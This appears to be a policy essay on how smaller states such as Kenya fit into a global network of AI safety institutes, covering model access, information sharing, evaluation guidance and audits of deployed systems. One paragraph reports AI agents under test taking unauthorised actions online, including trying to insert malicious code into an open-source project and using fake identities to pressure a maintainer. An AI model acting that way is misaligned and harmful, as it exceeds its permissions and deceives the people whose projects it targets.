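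A similar doubt is possible about ILINA. It advertised on the main forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose usual concerns are animal welfare, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. When ILINA narrowed its scope to catastrophic risk from AI and other sources, it moved closer to what donors in that field fund most readily. However, Abungu has also studied traditional African thought on the long-term future and the role of developing countries in governing AI risk. An American donor is unlikely to have suggested these subjects to a Nairobi law lecturer. On Acharya's account of localization, such work might be an early sign that Kenyans are adapting a foreign idea to their own traditions.

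Corporate money raises a greater conflict of interest. In 2025 Google commissioned the South African centre to design a training toolkit for African data protection authorities, the agencies that are supposed to hold companies like Google to account. Google had an interest in how the toolkit explained a company's duties, so readers would need to know how much influence it had over the text. The toolkit may still be excellent, and these authorities often have few other offers of training.

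The small number of experts and funders also makes it harder to tell whether reports are independent of one another. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* has among its co-authors staff of the South African centre and an employee of IDRC, the centre's main Canadian funder. Two other co-authors, Sumaya Nur Adan and Joanna Wiaterek, later led the study that found African evaluators had too little independence. The overlap doesn't discredit either paper, and it is hard to avoid in such a young field. But when the same proposals appear in several African reports, they may not have come from several independent groups.

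AI4D's measure of success is partly circular. The programme counts how many African and Asian countries improve their scores on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the South African centre produces with AI4D funding. The index rates countries partly on their policies for governing AI, and AI4D's grantees help governments write those policies. A British review could therefore count a country as a success because British-funded researchers gave it a higher score for adopting a strategy that other British-funded researchers had drafted.

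The centre has some protection against bias, since more than 150 researchers gather and check the data and the centre has promised to release all of it. The greater danger, as with indexes of government readiness for AI, is that a higher score mostly reflects new documents. FCDO could also count how many people from the university laboratories have a permanent job in their own country three years later, and record who pays them. This would cost little, and the count would be much harder than an index score to raise by publishing another strategy.

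## What the evidence means for a global oversight network

A global AI oversight network needs different things from different members. Kenyans can test how a model handles Kiswahili or mobile-money fraud far more easily than a British laboratory can, and they don't need an institute as large as Britain's to do it. Other jobs require legal powers, steady funding and engineers, which a demonstrative body does not have.

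### What smaller members can do for the network

Testing in local languages requires people who speak the language and can mark a model's answers each time new models appear. A body that only attends meetings can't do this. Kenya's team did it twice without a visible host or budget, so the network could probably manage for a few years by hiring speakers for each exercise. But hired markers disperse, and nobody is left who remembers why a prompt failed last time. Regular testing needs a rooted team, though a university could house it just as well as a ministry.

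A demonstrative body would be enough to receive incident warnings, because one official with a secure telephone can take a warning and pass it on. Sending warnings is harder, because banks and hospitals must first know whom to tell and trust that office with embarrassing facts. Computer emergency response teams already have some of this trust. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* notes that Africa had such teams in 2025 but that none hosted an AI safety office. Adding an AI specialist to a response team would probably be easier than building the same trust in a new office.

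Small members also need warnings about the leading institutes' own mistakes, because those mistakes could affect people in their countries. In July 2026, AI agents under test at the UK's institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The institute's staff found and disclosed the problem.

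Monitoring AI systems already in use requires an institution that has taken root and has legal authority in its own country. Its inspectors need records from ministries and hospitals that may not want to hand them over, and a title and a seat in an international network won't be enough to get them.

A demonstrative body can add legitimacy, at least for a while. Wählisch lists Kenya and India among the countries with institutes comparable to Britain's, although neither has a central body known to run its own tests. A president's signature on a declaration can also add legitimacy, without any institute. But if the network asks Kiswahili speakers to trust a safety standard that nobody in Kenya was able to check, Kenya's endorsement would give them little reason to do so, and one serious failure could make that obvious.

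The network's hardest job is to keep testing going if a leading member withdraws. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 test of AI agents, which went ahead because Singapore and the UK had their own software and engineers. If the UK had also left, Singapore would have been the only remaining member with experience of leading all three exercises. A replacement leader must have taken root and have access to models for testing that the departing country cannot cut off.

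### Who decides which models an institute may test

Most institutes can test frontier models only with the developer's consent, and Wählisch points out that harsh criticism might cost them access next time.

The developer's government can also cut access. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter.

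The department needed no new law or general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes an "is-informed" letter requiring this one company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access. The law firm called it unprecedented to use export controls on access to AI models. The department later authorised release to specific trusted partners and lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban had even shut out cyber defenders from partner countries.

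Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The UK's institute had helped test those safeguards before launch, but this did not protect British access.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving it to the UK's institute, although comparable American organisations had access. According to the newspaper, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public explanation. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release in the same period, so one refusal may not amount to a policy. Still, Britain's institute is the best funded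 in the network, and a small institute has much less to offer a developer in return for access.

Kenya's joint declaration with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the order applied to every foreign national whatever the company had promised. The rules that now govern such decisions are also hard for outsiders to read. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration finalised a framework for frontier models in August but declined to publish it. The think tank considers the framework voluntary in name only.

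The European Union has a partial remedy. Under its AI Act, a developer can be fined up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover if it does not make a model available for the European Commission to evaluate. The power to impose these fines starts on 2 August 2026, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. A developer will take that threat seriously because it wants European customers. Kenya could pass the same law, but a developer might prefer to leave the Kenyan market.

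A paper publicised by the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. An agreement between governments suits the problem that arose in June, because only the US government could have promised not to cut access. However, the United States would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, which was the reason it gave in June. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key companies have also committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. But a company that picks its own evaluators has little reason to pick one in Nairobi.

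Institutes can reliably fall back on open-weight models, because nobody can recall a copy they have already downloaded. These models were enough for the network's whole language test, but they can't give a country early warning of dangers that first appear in the strongest closed models.

### What the leading institutes should share

Members without model access depend on what the British and American institutes tell them. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed rules for what the two institutes should share in March, four months after the network first met. An institute would ask whether the information includes a company's secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security, then use the answers to sort the information into one of three groups.

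| Advice | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research, risk forecasts, detailed test methods, results for models already on the market |
| Withhold from the network | Access to unreleased models and their test results, model weights and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at developers |

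Thurnherr argues that a secret is more likely to leak when more institutes receive it. Suppose each institute had a 2 percent chance of leaking a given secret in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak would be about 4 percent with two institutes and 18 percent with ten. Stolen model weights could help a rival state catch up or give criminals a dangerous tool. Test methods can also be risky to share, because evaluators often have to bring out a model's harmful abilities, and a criminal could follow the same steps. A hostile government might also learn from test results that a line of research is more promising than it had thought.

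Developers that fear for their commercial secrets may also stop talking to an institute that cannot compel them, which would leave the institute with less to share. Thurnherr therefore suggests sharing the most sensitive material only with individual trusted allies.

Under these rules, a new evaluator would get much of what it needs in order to learn, but little of what it would need to check the leading institutes' verdict on a new model before release. Thurnherr asks which information Britain and the United States have an interest in sharing. That is a reasonable way to persuade their governments, but it doesn't address what Kenya needs. Members would agree on a definition of an incident, but the most serious reports from developers would stay in London and Washington. Thurnherr allows that less detailed reports might circulate. A short notice that a model has been stolen, without the technical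 details, would let a Kenyan bank prepare while revealing little to a thief.

Thurnherr also warned that the UK and US might lose their information advantage. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 suggests this could happen to the UK first. It would then have more in common with the smaller members than the proposal assumed.

### The network's guide for evaluators

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, guidance that a small team can use without anyone's permission. It covers only automated tests that put existing sets of questions to language models. The network's members expected new evaluators to start with such tests, which seems right.

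The guide asks an evaluator to decide first why the test is necessary, then define the ability to be measured, and then check that the chosen questions measure it and are neither too easy nor too hard. Free software, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, can then run the test. The members advise starting with a small trial, keeping complete logs, and comparing the automated judge with human markers on a representative sample. They also warn that a model may cheat by finding answers online, and that a commercial provider may serve a weaker version of a model than its developer tested.

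One piece of the guide's advice can be hard to follow in a language with few ready-made tests. Evaluators who adjust prompts to get the best out of a model should not report results on the same questions. The guide suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. With 200 Kiswahili questions, that might mean 4, 146 and 50. If the model got half of the final 50 right, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 7 if all 200 counted. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb, and a test that needs no tuning can use every question. But a Kenyan evaluator who needs more Kiswahili questions may have to write them, whereas evaluators working in English can usually download more.

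The guide doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results, and it excludes tests of agents and attempts to break a model's safeguards. It also has no method for translating questions. Kenya's most distinctive contribution so far is writing fraud tasks for agents, which the guide leaves out because the work involves both building new tests and testing agents. The members recommend other guides for several of the excluded subjects, so these gaps are partly a sensible division of labour.

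They leave open two questions that matter more to smaller states: what an evaluator with few resources should do first, and whether a version of a test that uses less computing power still counts as good practice. Without answers, a small team may skip the human check on its automated judge to save money. That would be a mistake in Kiswahili, where the automated judges did badly in the agent test.

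### Harms from AI systems already in use

A more basic criticism is that the institutes are testing the wrong things. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) argues that no institute's mandate includes monitoring AI after a government or company deploys it. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years.

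The paper's best example is a system that scores children's risk for the childcare authorities of a Latin American country, which the paper does not name. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks people by risk. But the event it predicted, entry into a programme that separates children from their families, happened to only about 3 children in 1,000. At the threshold for sending an alert, the model caught 73 percent of those cases. If alerts cover the 5 percent of children with the highest scores, the model would flag 5,000 out of 100,000 children. It would catch about 219 of the 300 who were later separated and miss the other 81. The system also scored children aged 16 and 17, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data.

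The system is a statistical model of 280 variables. Its faults lie in local records and in how caseworkers use the score, so no test of a frontier model would have found them. A government can also order its own ministry to open the files, a great advantage that it lacks with frontier models. In a smaller state, a modest institute may be able to achieve the most by working on deployed systems.

But political consent can be as hard to get as a developer's. The auditors delivered their report on the children's system in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it. An audit of a national job-matching system in the region is also unpublished. In India, Amnesty International was denied access to a welfare system in Telangana and could not examine it. Putting an institute under the ministry that buys the software would not solve this problem.

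Galdon Clavell and Magaard make two mistakes about the network. They count eleven members, but there are ten. They also describe the *International AI Safety Report* as the network's first report and treat its focus on frontier models as proof of the network's priorities. But an independent panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the report after the Bletchley summit, and the interim version came out in May 2024, six months before the network first met.

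The errors weaken the evidence but not the main argument, because even the network's test of fraud with simulated tools does not examine how a system behaves once a welfare office is using it. But the claim that every new institution has this gap is too strong. Australia's institute, for example, is supposed to advise regulators that already enforce consumer and privacy law.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the main shortage is of demand, since people will learn to audit once someone pays for audits. They want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding AI projects. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an auditors' association, so they would benefit from the rule. The rule is still a good idea, because it would give evaluators in smaller states the regular clients most of them lack. However, the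 clients would be foreign, and a government could lose interest when the loan ended. A funder could reduce that risk by requiring the ministry to hire a local evaluator and publish the findings.

### Four ways to organise the members

There are too few evaluators for every country to have its own equal institute, and a developer facing dozens of separate requests for the same model would probably refuse most of them. Equal institutes would be the easiest design to defend politically, because every country would have the same rights and none would have to trust a neighbour. The best argument for them is that repeated testing catches errors. Thurnherr warns that a network that avoids all duplication could end up with a research "monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same method and shares its mistakes. That supports having several independent testing teams, perhaps five or six, but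 not one in every country.

With tiers of membership, each member's access would depend on its security and skill. Thurnherr's advice to keep some material for trusted allies already implies such tiers. Lower-tier members might never move up, because they could not gain experience with models they were not allowed to test, and because the top tier would judge who was ready. Defenders of tiers can answer that an informal hierarchy exists anyway. With written criteria, Kenya would at least know what it had to do and have grounds to complain. As with the grading of human rights institutions, the judges would have to be willing to downgrade their friends. Small states would also have to be able to meet the criteria. The American order in June divided people by nationality, which Kenya could not have changed by improving its security.

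Members could specialise in what they do best, with Kenya taking Kiswahili and mobile-money fraud, for example, and Singapore taking leaks of personal data. The joint tests worked in much the same way, with the same risk that a poorer member does only the marking and never learns to run a test. Giving each member a whole job instead of one step would avoid this. Kenya could design a Kiswahili test, run it on open-weight models and publish the results under its own name. A second member would need to know how to repeat the test, or the network would lose its Kiswahili testing if the Kenyan team broke up.

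A regional body would pool scarce people and money. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposed an African AI Safety Institute in August 2025 as part of a five-point plan. The plan also included an early warning system with tests for more than 25 African languages, and a yearly AI safety forum at African Union level. The proposal rests partly on a finding that only 26.8 percent of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

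Nine months after Kenya joined the network, the paper stated that Africa had no dedicated AI safety institute. One of its co-authors, Stephanie Kasaon, was on Kenya's testing team, so this is strong evidence that the team was not yet a formal institute in the summer of 2025. The government could have set one up since.

The main danger for a regional institute is that no government would take responsibility for it. Each of the African Union's 55 members could wait for another to pay, and the Union has long relied on foreign donors for much of its programme spending. Regional bodies can fail, as the association of Latin American think tanks did. On the other hand, the continental disease-control agency that the African Union launched in 2017 pools specialists few members could afford alone. But health ministries already knew they needed laboratories, while few governments are asking for AI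 tests yet. A regional institute would be safer if it began with the few states willing to pay a share and let others join later.

A regional body would also be poorly placed to inspect national systems, since it could not order a Kenyan ministry to open its files. Frontier testing is better done jointly, because it depends on rare skills, expensive computing and bargaining power with developers, which countries can pool. Oversight of deployed systems depends on national law, so each country needs at least a small office for it, perhaps within a data protection authority. The quickest improvement would be to give Kenya a full role in the next joint test, because that requires no new treaty or institution.

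### The September call and the Manchester Compact

Governments are now asking for much more testing than their institutes could carry out. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) was published on 21 September with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The leaders called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and sharing of serious incident reports between governments. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and help verify compliance.

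Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore signed. By 22 September the United States and China had not, so the countries that host the leading developers had made no promise to enforce the tests. The signatories asked for countries in all regions to have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". A regional body or a published set of results might satisfy this wording, which does not require an institute in every country. But a government that relies on somebody else's evaluation still needs a few people who can judge its quality.

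In November, a smaller group of nine governments and nine companies went further on practical arrangements. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), they agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also recognised that the network could help make methods and results accessible across regions. Sierra Leone was the only African signatory. The developers, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to support qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves them free to refuse. The repository may be more useful to a small team than this promise, because the team could rerun a published test on an open-weight model and check whether it got the same result.

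Britain wants a wider agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails, but smaller states are unevenly equipped for them.

| Guardrail | What a smaller state would need | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Engineers who can test advanced models | Some experience in Singapore and Australia, little elsewhere |
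| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | An office that can receive a warning and act on it | Response teams in many countries, but few known AI specialists |
| Independent experts can check developers | Reliable access to models | Access mostly by consent |
| The public can be confident that AI does good | Inspection of systems in use at home | Fewer than twenty published audits across the Global South in ten years |

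The British government has also offered to share its institute's expertise with other countries. This could be valuable, but the announcement names no recipients and no budget for them. The same announcement reports another £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of British public services. Australia's whole institute has about £15 million, and Kenya's has no known budget.

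Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. This weakens its position in these talks, because it will be asking other governments to guarantee independent checks while its own institute still depends on developers' goodwill. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China to take part. A US commitment not to cut off allied evaluators without notice would help most members more than another declaration of principle.

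Kenya and Singapore are not individual members of the G20, but the African Union has had a seat since 2023. A working African institute could give the Union its own source of technical advice. Until one exists, British help is likely to go to national teams. The arrangement suggested for training grants, in which a local host takes over the salaries by an agreed date, would also suit that help.
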